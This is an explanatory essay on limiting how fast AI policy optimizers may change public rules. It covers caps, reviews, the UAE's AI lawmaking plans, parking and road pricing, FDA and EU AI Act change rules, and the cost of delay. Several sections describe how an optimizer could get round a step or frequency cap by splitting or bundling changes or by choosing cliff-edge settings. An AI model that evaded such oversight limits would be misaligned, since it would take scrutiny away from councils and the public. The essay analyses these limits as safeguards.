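# Limits on How Fast AI Systems May Change Public Policy, and What Waiting Costs

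## What would it mean to limit how fast an AI system changes policy?

Governments set many numbers, such as benefit rates, taxes, licence fees and pollution limits. Officials and legislators mostly revise these slowly, often once a year, and the public usually gets some chance to object. An AI system can search through possible settings far faster. If a government let such a system act on what it found, the system could change a rule many times before anyone accountable had looked at it. One remedy is to limit how often, or how far, the system may change policy before people examine the result. Such a limit protects public debate and oversight, but it also delays real improvements.

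An imaginary city council pays 100 a week to people who have lost their jobs. Its budget is fixed, so if the payment goes up, the council has to stop paying recipients sooner after they find work. Every Monday an AI system resets the payment. It asks recipients to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then moves the payment in whichever direction it estimates will raise the average score. The council meets once a quarter.

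This system is a policy optimizer, meaning that it adjusts public rules, rates or allocations to raise a measured outcome. The council's meeting is a review, in which accountable people examine a proposed change and can approve, alter or reject it. The time between reviews, called the review interval, is thirteen weeks, so thirteen weekly changes can take effect between meetings. If each change raises the payment by 2 per cent, a payment of 100 at one meeting will be about 129 by the next.

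A rate limit is a rule that restricts how often or how far policy may change between reviews. A frequency cap restricts the number of changes in a given period. With a cap of one change a quarter, the system could still move the payment from 100 to 150 in one change. A step cap restricts the size of the change between one review and the next. With a step cap of 5 per cent, the system could still change the payment every week, but it would have to keep it between 95 and 105 until the council's next review. A council that feared large mistakes would want the step cap, while one whose caseworkers could not keep up with weekly changes would want the frequency cap. A council could also adopt both.

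The cost of waiting is the welfare lost because a beneficial change takes effect later than it could have. Suppose the system predicts that a new setting would raise the life satisfaction of 10,000 recipients by 0.1 points each, and the council's rules delay the change by twelve weeks. The loss is 10,000 × 0.1 × 12/52, or about 231 WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. This figure holds only if the prediction is right. If the setting would instead have lowered life satisfaction by the same amount, the delay prevented a loss of about 231 WELLBYs.

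### Drafting, recommending and acting

Discussions of AI in government often fail to distinguish three jobs: drafting rules, recommending settings and changing settings. A drafting system writes the text of a rule, and people decide whether to enact it. The US Department of Transportation, for example, has already begun to draft rules with AI. A drafting system can produce more text than a legislature can review, but no rule changes until the legislature acts.

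A system that recommends settings gives officials a figure to consider. In the imaginary city, the council would receive a suggested payment before each meeting and vote on it. Software that advises officials in roughly this way is common. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) reports more than 150 predictive tools in US federal civilian agencies, with uses ranging from finding facts to writing binding rules.

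When a system changes settings itself, no vote is needed, and the new payment has legal force as soon as the system computes it. Software already sets a few narrow prices this way. On some American toll lanes, the charge changes every few minutes as traffic builds. The legal scholars Cuéllar and Huq describe hypothetical cases that go much further. In one, a legislature enacts a pollution standard for factories as a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The algorithm would reset the targets as companies and their customers changed their behaviour. In another, lawmakers set the goal of slowing an epidemic as much as possible, and an algorithm keeps recalculating who should get vaccines as data on the disease come in. Cuéllar and Huq find this approach attractive because a legislature can act only occasionally and the text of a law is fixed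 when it passes, whereas a rule that updates itself can use information that nobody had at that time.

A rate limit matters most where the system can change policy on its own, because elsewhere a human already decides whether its output becomes law. In practice, that difference can shrink. If the council approved every recommendation without reading it, its quarterly vote would delay changes without providing any scrutiny.

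### The plan of the United Arab Emirates

The clearest public plan for AI in lawmaking comes from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). On 14 April 2025 its government announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones, and set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the work. *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the government planned a database that would link legislation to court judgments and data from public services, track the effects of laws and suggest updates. Officials projected that lawmaking could become up to 70 per cent faster. A month later the General Secretariat of the Cabinet, the office in charge, briefed more than 120 officials. It expected the legislative cycle to shrink from months to weeks and assured them that human legislators would approve and issue every regulation, according to *The General Secretariat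 of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) on the government's legal portal, UAE Legislation.

The General Secretariat set out the idea more fully in a white paper, written with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC and launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Its subtitle describes a move from a static rulebook to a "living" regulatory system. The plan centres on a "digital twin", a software copy of the country's whole body of law that is updated as the law changes. According to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the twin would monitor events, propose amendments, simulate their effects on the economy and society, and connect to enforcement and the courts. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, another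 law firm's account, adds a detail that makes the plan more like the imaginary council. The system would measure each new law against chosen metrics while the law was in force and recommend changes, which policymakers could make through "targeted guidance" or "local adjustments".

The UAE government has consistently said that humans must keep the authority to decide. The white paper describes a framework called Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, in which AI assists legislators and humans make the decision at every critical point. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, told an audience in Davos that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). One of the guiding principles that Pinsent Masons listed puts the coherence and clarity of legislation ahead of "faster law".

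Neither the official summary nor the law firm's account mentions any limit on how often or how far the rules may change. Human approval can partly serve as a limit, but only while the people approving take their time, and the government also wants to save time. If officials cut the time a law takes from 100 days to 30, any law that people now examine for more than 30 days must get less examination. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects businesses to face more frequent rule changes if the plan succeeds.

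In April 2026 the government added a much broader target. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, includes his statement that AI would "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time". It also includes a warning to ministers and directors general that the government would assess them partly on how fast they put the new standards into practice.

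This is closer to a system that acts on its own than anything in the January white paper. The two appear compatible, since the April target concerns the daily work of departments and the white paper concerns legislation. But the April framework also provides for redesigning "government policies, processes, and procedures" around AI, and much of what people experience as policy is departmental procedure, such as the order in which inspectors visit restaurants or the list of documents an applicant must supply. A promise that humans will sign every law does not settle who will change such procedures, or how often.

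The government's work so far is more modest. In May 2026 the Cabinet approved a list of first-phase services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to the Dubai Media Office. The government also launched four AI agents that month. According to the office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, one supports procurement teams, one helps verify data in tax audits, one finds information for customer-service staff and one manages IT support. The office did not describe any of them as setting a rate or changing a rule. In June the prime minister approved a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, but according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the government had not yet published the legal instruments through which the authority would act.

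The legislative system was still under development in late November 2026, according to *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. Al Hammadi repeated the 70 per cent figure there, so it remains a target nineteen months after officials first gave it. The government hopes to open the system to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, with specialists reviewing its drafts, according to *مريم الحمادي* (2026), from the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan. In the same speech, Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence. She wanted the applicant to be able to find out who was responsible and to contest a wrong or biased decision. Such an agent can apply a rule to one case after another at any speed without changing the rule.

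Days later the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run agents. The strategy aims to cut the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies by at least half. The Cabinet also reviewed the plan for Mira, an assistant through which people will use government services from March 2027, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Seventeen partners have since joined FedAI, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). The evidence from Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, is thinner. The Datatech Times' *OpenAI and Abu Dhabi launch machine-readable government platform* (2026), drafted by the outlet's AI assistant from a company announcement, describes a working system that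 converts government policy into rules a computer can process. This would be a tool for complying with policy. Machine-readable rules are easier to change quickly, but nothing in the article indicates that the system changes rules itself.

So by the end of 2026 the UAE had office assistants in service and a system for making recommendations on the way. Its experience will also be of limited relevance to democracies. The country's elected representatives sit in an advisory assembly, half of whose members are appointed, so the plan can test whether software and civil servants can revise rules quickly, but not whether a parliament and an opposition could keep up.

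### Setting taxes in a simulation

For some years, researchers have let AI systems freely change tax rates for simulated people. The best-known early example is the AI Economist, which a team at Salesforce presented in 2020. It used reinforcement learning to train, at the same time, simulated workers to earn and a simulated planner to tax them, with each adapting to the other.

Two successors replaced the simulated workers with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the hope of more human-like behaviour. In *TaxAgent* (2025), these models play the taxpayers, and the system adjusts tax rates as they respond, to find the best social outcome. *LLM Economist* (2025) treats taxation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers choose their best reply. The planner announces marginal tax rates, starting from the US federal brackets, and simulated people with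 limited rationality decide how to respond. The planner then receives a single number as its reward and tries again. The paper presents this as a place to optimize and audit fiscal policy before anyone uses similar algorithms in the real world.

*LLM Economist* observes that how strongly people react to a tax depends on the tax rates already in force, so each change alters the behaviour on which the planner based its calculation. Because the best rate therefore keeps changing, an optimizer has a reason to keep recalculating, which counts against a low cap on how often it may change taxes. I would give this argument limited weight, since it is an equally good reason to pause after each change and see what people actually do.

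Researchers can use simulations of this kind to test whether a search method finds tax schedules that score better than a standard schedule on the simulation's own measure of welfare. They can also catch a badly chosen goal before it harms anyone. Any real gain would depend on real taxpayers behaving as the simulated ones do, which a simulation cannot establish. Nor can a simulation measure what people lose by waiting for a policy, because nobody goes without anything while it runs.

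### Proposals for a cap

Little has been written on explicit caps for policy optimizers. Cuéllar and Huq discuss related concerns but don't propose a cap. They worry that a self-updating standard may drift because of a badly specified reward or deliberate interference, and they ask whether experts and accountable officials should then step in again. Their remedies include "tripwires" against abuses such as excessive coercion, capture by private interests and violations of due process. They also suggest that the law might require periodic audits for bias, and that a rule that fails might be repealed.

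In the imaginary city, a tripwire might halt the system if evictions doubled, whereas a cap would halt it after one change, or after a move of 5 per cent, even if every indicator looked healthy. A tripwire works only if someone has foreseen the harm and chosen an indicator that will detect it. A cap doesn't require that foresight, so it delays good changes as well as bad ones. Periodic audits resemble reviews at fixed intervals, but a rule could keep changing automatically between audits.

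An earlier proposal, *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017), concerns who should do the reviewing. When a human is in the loop, an operator watches an automated system and corrects it. Rahwan argues that this is enough when everyone shares the goal, such as landing a plane safely. But before an algorithm allocates resources across an economy, society must agree on which values to trade off against each other and on who gains and who loses. Rahwan adds that an algorithm that learns from experience may shift those trade-offs beyond what its programmers intended. His argument implies a slower pace, because one operator can check a new payment in an afternoon, but recipients, taxpayers and employers need far longer to decide whether they accept it.

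The arguments about caps come mostly from older work on how legislatures deliberate and how algorithms learn. Cuéllar and Huq expect the ordinary friction of law and politics to give self-updating rules legitimacy and limit severe errors, but also to reduce the benefits of such rules.

Supporters of a limit argue that people can govern themselves only if they have time to understand a change, oppose it and reject it, and that a system which changes a rule thirteen times between meetings takes that time away. Opponents argue that the people a rule should serve lose out each week that a better setting has been found but not used, and that a council can keep control by choosing the goal and stopping the system when it makes a mistake.

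## What forms can a limit take, and which are already in use?

A frequency cap gives people time to adjust to each change, and a step cap limits the harm that any one mistake can do. But small steps add up. If the council in the imaginary city approves a rise of 5 per cent at every quarterly meeting, a payment of 100 becomes about 122 after one year and 148 after two, without anyone having voted on a rise of nearly half. Under a 10 per cent limit on the total change in a year, the system would have to stop after about two such rises unless the council voted to lift the limit.

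A waiting period is the time between the announcement of a change and the day it takes effect. If the city announces on 1 March that the payment will be reduced on 1 April, a recipient has a month to look for extra income or complain to a councillor. A waiting period doesn't keep the payment stable, because the system could still announce another change every week, each with a month's notice.

Automatic expiry makes a change temporary unless someone renews it. If the council does nothing, the payment returns to its earlier level, whereas under the other limits a change that nobody reviews stays in force. The people who want the change therefore have to keep making the case for it. The city will lose some good changes when the council is too busy to renew them, and it will gain little protection if the council renews everything in a single hurried vote.

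The last form is a pre-approved range. The council decides in advance that any payment between 90 and 110 is acceptable, and the system can change the payment freely within that range, every hour if necessary. The council needs to review the payment again only when the system needs to go outside the range. This form involves the least waiting but requires the most foresight, because the council must judge settings that nobody has tried. Unlike a step cap of 5 per cent, which starts afresh after each review, a range stays the same until the council changes it.

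### Parking and road prices

San Francisco applies a frequency cap, a step cap and a range to its parking meter prices. The SFMTA, the city's transport agency, raises the hourly price on a block by $0.25 when drivers fill 80 per cent or more of the spaces, and lowers it by $0.25 when they fill less than 60 per cent. It may change a block's price at most once every 28 days. The price must stay between $0.50 and a ceiling that was $13 from July 2025 and rises by $1 each year.

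Together the step and frequency caps allow a block's price to move by about $3.25 a year, but the agency uses much less than that. According to SFMTA's *Citywide Meter Rate Adjustments*, it changes prices about once a quarter, with recent changes on 20 October 2025 and 12 January 2026, so a price can move by about $1 a year. The agency moved somewhat faster during the pilot programme that began in 2011, changing prices every two months over two years, according to *Pricing Parking by Demand* (Pierce and Shoup, 2013).

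SFMTA's *On-Street Parking Pricing Policies* (2021) acknowledges that more dynamic pricing is technically possible, but the agency changed prices slowly because it wanted prices that drivers could understand and that it could display on a meter. The slow pace may also have done little harm. In its last adjustment in the pilot areas before it extended the scheme in 2017, the SFMTA left the price unchanged at 81 per cent of meters because those blocks were already within the target.

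The agency's appointed board sets the formula and the price range by resolution, and the Director of Transportation sets prices within them without a vote on each one. A proposal to change the formula or the range leads to a new review. The cap limits the staff who apply the formula, but the board can change it. The board has changed the formula or the range several times, and the cap rose from $8 in early 2021 to $13 by July 2025. In April 2025 the city also approved a general rise in meter rates, which was meant to help close a projected deficit of $320 million rather than to keep spaces free, as the formula is, according to ABC7 News' *SF approves parking meter rate hike* (2025).

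In Emeryville, a small city across the bay, the elected city council decides every change. *Parking Meter Rates*, a section of the municipal code, lets the council change prices in two parking zones by resolution, by at most $0.50 at a time and no more than once every 60 days. Prices can therefore move by about $3 a year, almost the same as in San Francisco, but the two cities provide very different amounts of human review.

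Singapore uses a regular review to adjust its road charges. Its Land Transport Authority (LTA) charges drivers on busy roads at rates that vary by place and time of day. The LTA reviews those rates every quarter, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Reviewing Implementation of Increase in ERP Rates* (2026). It bases each review on traffic speed. LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026* (2026) gives the target as 45–65 km/h on expressways and 20–30 km/h on other main roads. When traffic stays below the target, the LTA raises the charge, and its recent rises have been $1.00 each.

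The LTA also uses automatic expiry. On 25 May 2026, its *Revised ERP Rates from 2 June 2026* (2026) announced discounts at six locations for the June school holidays and a return to the old rates on 29 June, so the LTA needed no further decision to end the discounts. The notice also announced rises starting on 29 June, which gave drivers five weeks' warning.

Even with quarterly reviews, a change can take longer than a quarter. Around Orchard Road, a shopping district where driving had been free since April 2020, speeds fell below the target in October 2025 and stayed there. The LTA said in March 2026 that it was watching the area. It brought back a weekday charge of $1.00 on 7 September 2026, eleven months after the slowdown began and with one week's notice, according to LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 7 September 2026* (2026).

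Parliament gets involved late in this process. Charges rose on some expressways on 23 March 2026, while petrol prices were also rising, and a member of parliament, Rachel Ong, asked whether the government would reconsider the timing. The acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, replied on 7 April, two weeks after the increase took effect, that the charge exists to manage congestion and that speeds had been too low, the Ministry of Transport reported. A review based on one indicator can be quick and predictable, but someone else has to raise what it doesn't measure, such as whether drivers can afford the charge.

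### Medical software and the EU AI Act

Medical software that keeps learning after it goes on sale resembles a policy optimizer more than a parking meter does. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes with the device, and the FDA reviews them together.

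The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* lists three parts of such a plan: a description of each change, a protocol for testing it against criteria fixed in advance, and an assessment of benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without asking again. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept the three parts.

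The FDA sets no general cap on how often a device may be updated. The manufacturer states how often it expects to update the device, which may be once a year or continuously, and whether software will install the updates automatically. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that manufacturers define guardrails. In effect, the manufacturer proposes its own limit and the FDA decides whether to accept it.

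A new review is generally necessary when the manufacturer wants to make a significant change outside the plan, or makes a planned change by a different method. The FDA gives the example of a hypothetical patient monitor whose plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. In one scenario, the retrained software can also predict that a patient will become unstable, which the old version could not do. The manufacturer must return to the FDA before it advertises this new ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, a manufacturer of ventilator software must return because it made the planned change but checked the result against a different standard from the one in the protocol.

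A council could use this idea by approving a range of payments and the evidence the system must produce before changing payments within that range.

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Such a system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", it counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. But under Recital 128, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the first assessment.

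EU legislators wrote this rule, but providers have considerable influence over how strictly it limits them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that a provider can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that foresees many changes at the start will seldom need a second assessment. Nobody yet knows how the rule will work in practice, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028.

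Both schemes also have an advantage that a council would lack. The FDA can set a pass mark for false alarms because nobody wants more of them, but no such test can settle whether unemployed people should get more money for fewer weeks.

### Thirty days' notice and the emergency exception

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets a waiting period for US federal agencies, which must normally publish a final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. This period usually comes after the agency has considered public comments, so its main use is to let people prepare. Nobody has to approve the rule again when the 30 days end. A new review happens only if someone starts one, for example by suing the agency or persuading Congress to overturn the rule.

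The agency can skip the wait if the rule grants an exemption or relieves a restriction, presumably because people need less time to prepare for changes that help them. A council could likewise let benefit increases take effect at once while cuts waited a month. This would reduce the harm from waiting, but it wouldn't work in the imaginary city, because every increase in the payment there also makes the payment end sooner for people who find work.

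An agency can also skip the wait if it finds "good cause" and publishes that finding with the rule. Some such exception is hard to avoid. If a factory closed and 3,000 people lost their jobs in a week, few residents would want the council to wait until its next quarterly meeting. But the agency that wants to move faster is also the first to decide whether it has good cause, and a court reviews that decision only if someone sues.

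A policy optimizer would make this problem worse, because it can estimate the harm from delaying every change it proposes. If the council allowed an exception whenever delay would reduce welfare, every change the system predicted to be beneficial would qualify, and the limit would have no effect. The exception should therefore require a person to declare that a specific event has occurred, and officials should be able to verify that event, such as a flood or a sudden jump in benefit claims.

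San Francisco's parking rules show how a city can limit an exception. In 2024, SFMTA rules allowed the price near certain venues to rise to $18 an hour during special events, even if the normal ceiling was lower. The Director of Transportation decided which events qualified, under a loose definition that covered concerts, street festivals and any similar event likely to attract many drivers. The other terms were much stricter. The exception applied only in mapped areas and from at most four hours before an event, and the price could change by only $0.50 at a time, no more than once every 28 days.

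Even a confined exception can become routine for the people who live where it applies. Garrett De La Concepcion, who lives a few blocks from the city's basketball arena and depends on street parking, told ABC7 News that he pays about $20 on an ordinary day and close to $60 when there is a game or a concert.

Emergency changes to public policy need an end date too. The council could make each change expire at its next meeting unless members vote to keep it, and count it towards the annual limit. Officials who made an emergency change in March could then change less in June.

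### Splitting and bundling

A system can get around a step cap by making many small changes instead of one large one. If the council's 5 per cent cap applied to each change instead of to the whole period between reviews, thirteen weekly rises of 5 per cent would take the payment from 100 to about 189 by the next meeting. This can happen without anyone intending it, simply because the system calculates each week that a slightly higher payment would raise the average score.

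The remedy is to measure every change from the last setting that people approved. In the FDA's patient monitor example, for instance, the share of real emergencies that the software detects may not fall more than a fixed margin below the original device's share. Suppose the original detects 90 per cent and the margin is two percentage points. Detection must then stay at or above 88 per cent, however many updates there are. If the manufacturer compared each update with the previous one instead, five updates could lower detection to 80 per cent.

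A large change can also be split across several settings at once. Suppose the imaginary city pays 100 a week for up to 20 weeks, a maximum of 2,000. Cutting both the payment and the number of weeks by 5 per cent would leave 95 a week for 19 weeks, or 1,805. Each cut is within the cap, but together they reduce the most a recipient can get by almost 10 per cent.

A permitted change to one system can also disrupt separate systems that rely on it. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores surgical patients' risk, and others use the scores to suggest anaesthetic doses and adjust ward alarms. The first system's provider releases a routine update, within its approved plan, that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The other systems' providers had tested them on the old scores, so the ward alarms may now work less well although nobody has changed them. Public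 programmes also depend on each other. If a housing office uses the tax office's definition of income, a permitted change to that definition can change who gets help with rent.

Bundling several changes into one is a way around a frequency cap. A system allowed one change a quarter could alter the payment, the job-search rules and the deadline for appeals at once. The council would have to accept or reject the whole package, and if hardship then increased, the council would struggle to tell which part was responsible. Many US state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject, partly to stop legislators from attaching unpopular measures to popular ones. The FDA similarly recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, each tied to its own test.

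Bundling changes is not always a problem. San Francisco's quarterly adjustment of parking prices can cover blocks all over the city, but every price follows the same published formula, and the SFMTA posts a spreadsheet showing the change on each block. A driver who objects to one price can look it up without understanding the rest.

### Should a cap count settings or people?

A step cap can also fail when the system makes one small change. Suppose the city pays a housing benefit of 50 a week to every household with an income below 400 a week. There are 40,000 recipients, so the city spends 2 million a week. Of these households, 12,000 have an income of at least 392, because a full-time job at the minimum wage pays 395.

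The system now lowers the benefit's income limit from 400 to 392. This 2 per cent change is well within a 5 per cent step cap, so it needs no review, but 12,000 households lose the whole benefit. If the system had instead cut the benefit by 5 per cent, the most the cap allows, each household would have lost 2.50 a week. The system could also raise the income limit to 440, which would add 500 households if few people earn between 400 and 440.

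| Change | Size of the change in the setting | Households affected | Money lost or gained per week | Share of all payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit cut from 50 to 47.50 | 5% | 40,000 | 100,000 lost | 5% |
| Income limit lowered from 400 to 392 | 2% | 12,000 | 600,000 lost | 30% |
| Income limit raised from 400 to 440 | 10% | 500 | 25,000 gained | 1.25% |

The cap allows the change that takes 600,000 a week from poor households, but blocks the one that would give 25,000 to a few hundred more. A policy optimizer is also likely to find changes like the one to 392, because when it searches for the largest predicted gain within the cap, it will tend to pick settings where a small move has a large effect.

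Regulators of AI products have run into the same difficulty. In one case that CERRE considers, a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants, and its staff use the vendor's settings screen to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the system's risks even though nobody has changed its code or training data, and it's unclear whether EU law would require a new assessment. Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, the guidelines do not settle who must ensure that smaller modifications comply. Computing power is easy to count, but a company could stay below the one-third threshold and still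 change how a model behaves.

A step cap on policy should therefore count effects on people. In the housing example, the council could require a review of any change that moves more than 5 per cent of all payments. That rule would hold the cut in the income limit for review and allow the increase. The council should add gains and losses together instead of subtracting one from the other. Otherwise the system could take the benefit from 12,000 households and give it to 12,000 others, and the change would count as zero.

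The council would need a second limit for individual households. A change that took the whole benefit from 2,000 households would move only 100,000 a week, exactly 5 per cent of payments. The council could require a review whenever any household would lose more than a tenth of its total support from the city's programmes.

The main objection to capping effects is that they must be estimated, whereas anyone can check a setting. If the optimizer makes the estimate, the cap depends on the judgement of the system it is supposed to restrain. But officials can calculate much of the effect without a forecast, by applying the proposed rule to the households already on the city's records to see who would gain or lose, and how much. Money is only a rough guide to welfare, but they can do this before anything changes.

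Existing records can't show how people will respond, for example by working fewer hours to stay below the new limit, and they may miss people who have never applied. The council should therefore also keep a cap on settings, loose enough that it seldom blocks a harmless change. In some areas, such as pollution standards, nobody has a list of the people affected, so a cap on settings may be the only kind officials can enforce.

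## How much welfare is lost while people wait?

The imaginary city lost about 231 WELLBYs by delaying one good change for twelve weeks. A council choosing a review interval needs to know the total loss from all the changes it will delay. Let b be the yearly value of a typical improvement, r the number of improvements the policy optimizer finds per year, and D the review interval in years.

An improvement waits until the next review, which may be anywhere from a day to almost the whole interval D away. If improvements are found at random times, the average wait is D/2, so the average welfare loss is b × D/2 per improvement and r × b × D/2 per year.

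A change that raises life satisfaction by 0.01 points for one million people is worth 10,000 WELLBYs a year. With one review a year, the change is delayed by six months on average, so people lose 5,000 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000, which makes the loss £65 million for each improvement. With two such improvements a year, the annual loss is £130 million.

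If reviews were free, the council should hold them constantly. Suppose instead that each one costs c. A council that reviews policy every D years holds 1/D reviews a year and spends c/D on them, so the total yearly cost is

r × b × D/2 + c/D

A longer interval raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the two parts are equal, which gives

D = √(2c / (r × b))

In 1913 the engineer Ford W. Harris published a formula of the same form for how many parts a factory should make in one batch. The factory paid to set up its machines for each batch and to store the parts it had not yet used. Here, the setup cost corresponds to what the council spends on each review, and the storage cost corresponds to the welfare the public loses while waiting.

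The table uses two improvements a year, each worth 10,000 WELLBYs, or £130 million, a year.

| Cost of one review | Best interval | Yearly cost of waiting and reviews at that interval | Yearly cost with annual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 6½ weeks | £32 million | £132 million |
| £10 million | 14½ weeks | £72 million | £140 million |
| £65 million | 8½ months | £184 million | £195 million |

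An annual review cycle costs about four times as much as the best cycle when each review is cheap, but only 6 per cent more when a review costs £65 million. A council doesn't need to find the exact best interval, because one twice as long raises the total cost by only a quarter.

The cost of a review depends mainly on who takes part. A team of analysts and a short consultation might cost £2 million. If each of the million people affected spent five hours on the proposals, and their time was worth £13 an hour, the review would cost £65 million, not counting staff. Only costs that don't depend on how many changes a review covers belong in c. If most of the work is examining each change separately, the council gains little by saving changes up for one meeting and might as well consider each one when it is proposed.

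The formula also assumes that a review takes no time. If officials need three months to decide after each review opens, every improvement comes three months later, and the loss in this example grows by 5,000 WELLBYs a year. Holding reviews more often would not prevent this additional loss.

A strict frequency cap can do much more damage than a long interval. Suppose the optimizer finds two improvements a year, but the council allows only one change a year, without bundling. The queue grows by one improvement a year, so after ten years ten are waiting and people are losing 100,000 WELLBYs a year.

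### How the Treasury prices a WELLBY

The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates, both in 2019 prices. The lower estimate starts from HM Treasury's value of £70,158 for a quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life in full health. The Treasury assumed that a healthy person scores about 8 for life satisfaction and that a life no better than death scores 1. A year in full health is therefore worth seven points, which makes each point worth about £10,000. The higher estimate, about £16,000, comes from the rate at which extra income raises life satisfaction for someone on average earnings.

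This is still the official value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the main manual for judging public spending, sends readers to the wellbeing guidance for the latest figure. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. She referred to the 2021 text and announced no new value, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

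Officials are supposed to adjust the value for inflation and economic growth. The Scottish Government's evaluation *Child poverty pathfinders in Dundee and Glasgow* raised the lower estimate from £10,000 to £11,952 in 2023–24 prices. The same adjustment would raise £13,000 to about £15,500, and the loss from annual review to about £78 million per improvement.

The score for a life no better than death is less certain. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) reports published estimates from 0.56 to 6.05. If the Treasury had used scores in that range instead of 1, its lower estimate would have been between about £9,400 and £36,000 per WELLBY. The best interval changes proportionally less, because the formula for it takes a square root. At £36,000 per WELLBY, the best interval for a £2 million review falls from six and a half weeks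 to just under four.

### Moving part of the way

A step cap delays only part of a change, and the first part usually brings the most benefit. If the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best setting, moving halfway there cuts the loss to a quarter, which achieves three quarters of the gain. This is because a payment slightly below the best one does little harm, but each further cut does more harm than the last.

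Suppose the imaginary city pays 100 a week, the best payment is 120, and each of the 10,000 recipients would be 0.16 points more satisfied at 120. Staying at 100 loses 1,600 WELLBYs a year, or 400 a quarter. The table compares a step cap of 5 a quarter with a rule that keeps the payment at 100 for three quarters and then allows the full change to 120.

| Quarter | Payment under the step cap | WELLBYs lost under the step cap | WELLBYs lost if the payment stays at 100 |
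|---|---|---|---|
| First | 105 | 225 | 400 |
| Second | 110 | 100 | 400 |
| Third | 115 | 25 | 400 |
| Fourth | 120 | 0 | 0 (payment now 120) |
| Whole year | | 350 | 1,200 |

Both rules bring the payment to 120 on the same day, but the step cap causes less than a third as much welfare loss before then. A cautious council therefore has a good reason to let the system start at once and take small steps.

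The advantage disappears where a rule has a cliff edge. In the earlier housing example, 12,000 households with incomes of 395 a week lost their benefit when the income limit fell from 400 to 392. If the system later undid the mistake by raising the limit in steps of 2, none of those households would regain the benefit until the second step, when the limit reached 396 and they all qualified again.

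Small steps also fail when the best setting moves faster than the cap allows. If rising rents push the best payment up by 6 a quarter, a system that is allowed to raise it by only 5 falls behind by 1 more each quarter, and the welfare loss grows with the square of the gap.

### The silica rule

Governments rarely publish estimates of the welfare lost to a delay, but figures exist for one American safety rule. Workers breathe in silica dust when they cut concrete or sandblast surfaces, and it can cause lung cancer and silicosis, a disabling lung disease. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted its limit on exposure in 1971. In February 2011 it sent a stricter limit to the White House office that reviews federal rules. The office normally has 90 days for a review, but this one took two and a half years, and public comment began only in September 2013, according to the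 Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Delayed Rule to Protect Workers from Harmful Silica Dust*.

When OSHA proposed its silica rule, it predicted average net benefits of $2.8 billion to $4.7 billion a year over 60 years, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *OSHA rule targets worker exposure silica* (2013). At that rate, the review's overrun of about two and a quarter years implies a loss of $6.3 billion to $10.6 billion. This estimate is rough because it relies on OSHA's own forecast and because the diseases take years to develop, so much of the harm from a delay in 2012 would appear decades later.

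Estimates of the deaths differ by a factor of five. OSHA estimated that 600 people had died of silicosis during the first two years of the review, according to Safety+Health's *OMB silica review* (2013). But many of them would have breathed in the dust long before 2011, too early for a new rule to have saved them. The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, estimated in *More American Workers Will Die as Silica Rule Delayed* that stricter rules could have prevented 120 deaths in those two years. That number assumes the rules were already in force, but OSHA still had to hear from the public and did not issue the final rule until March 2016.

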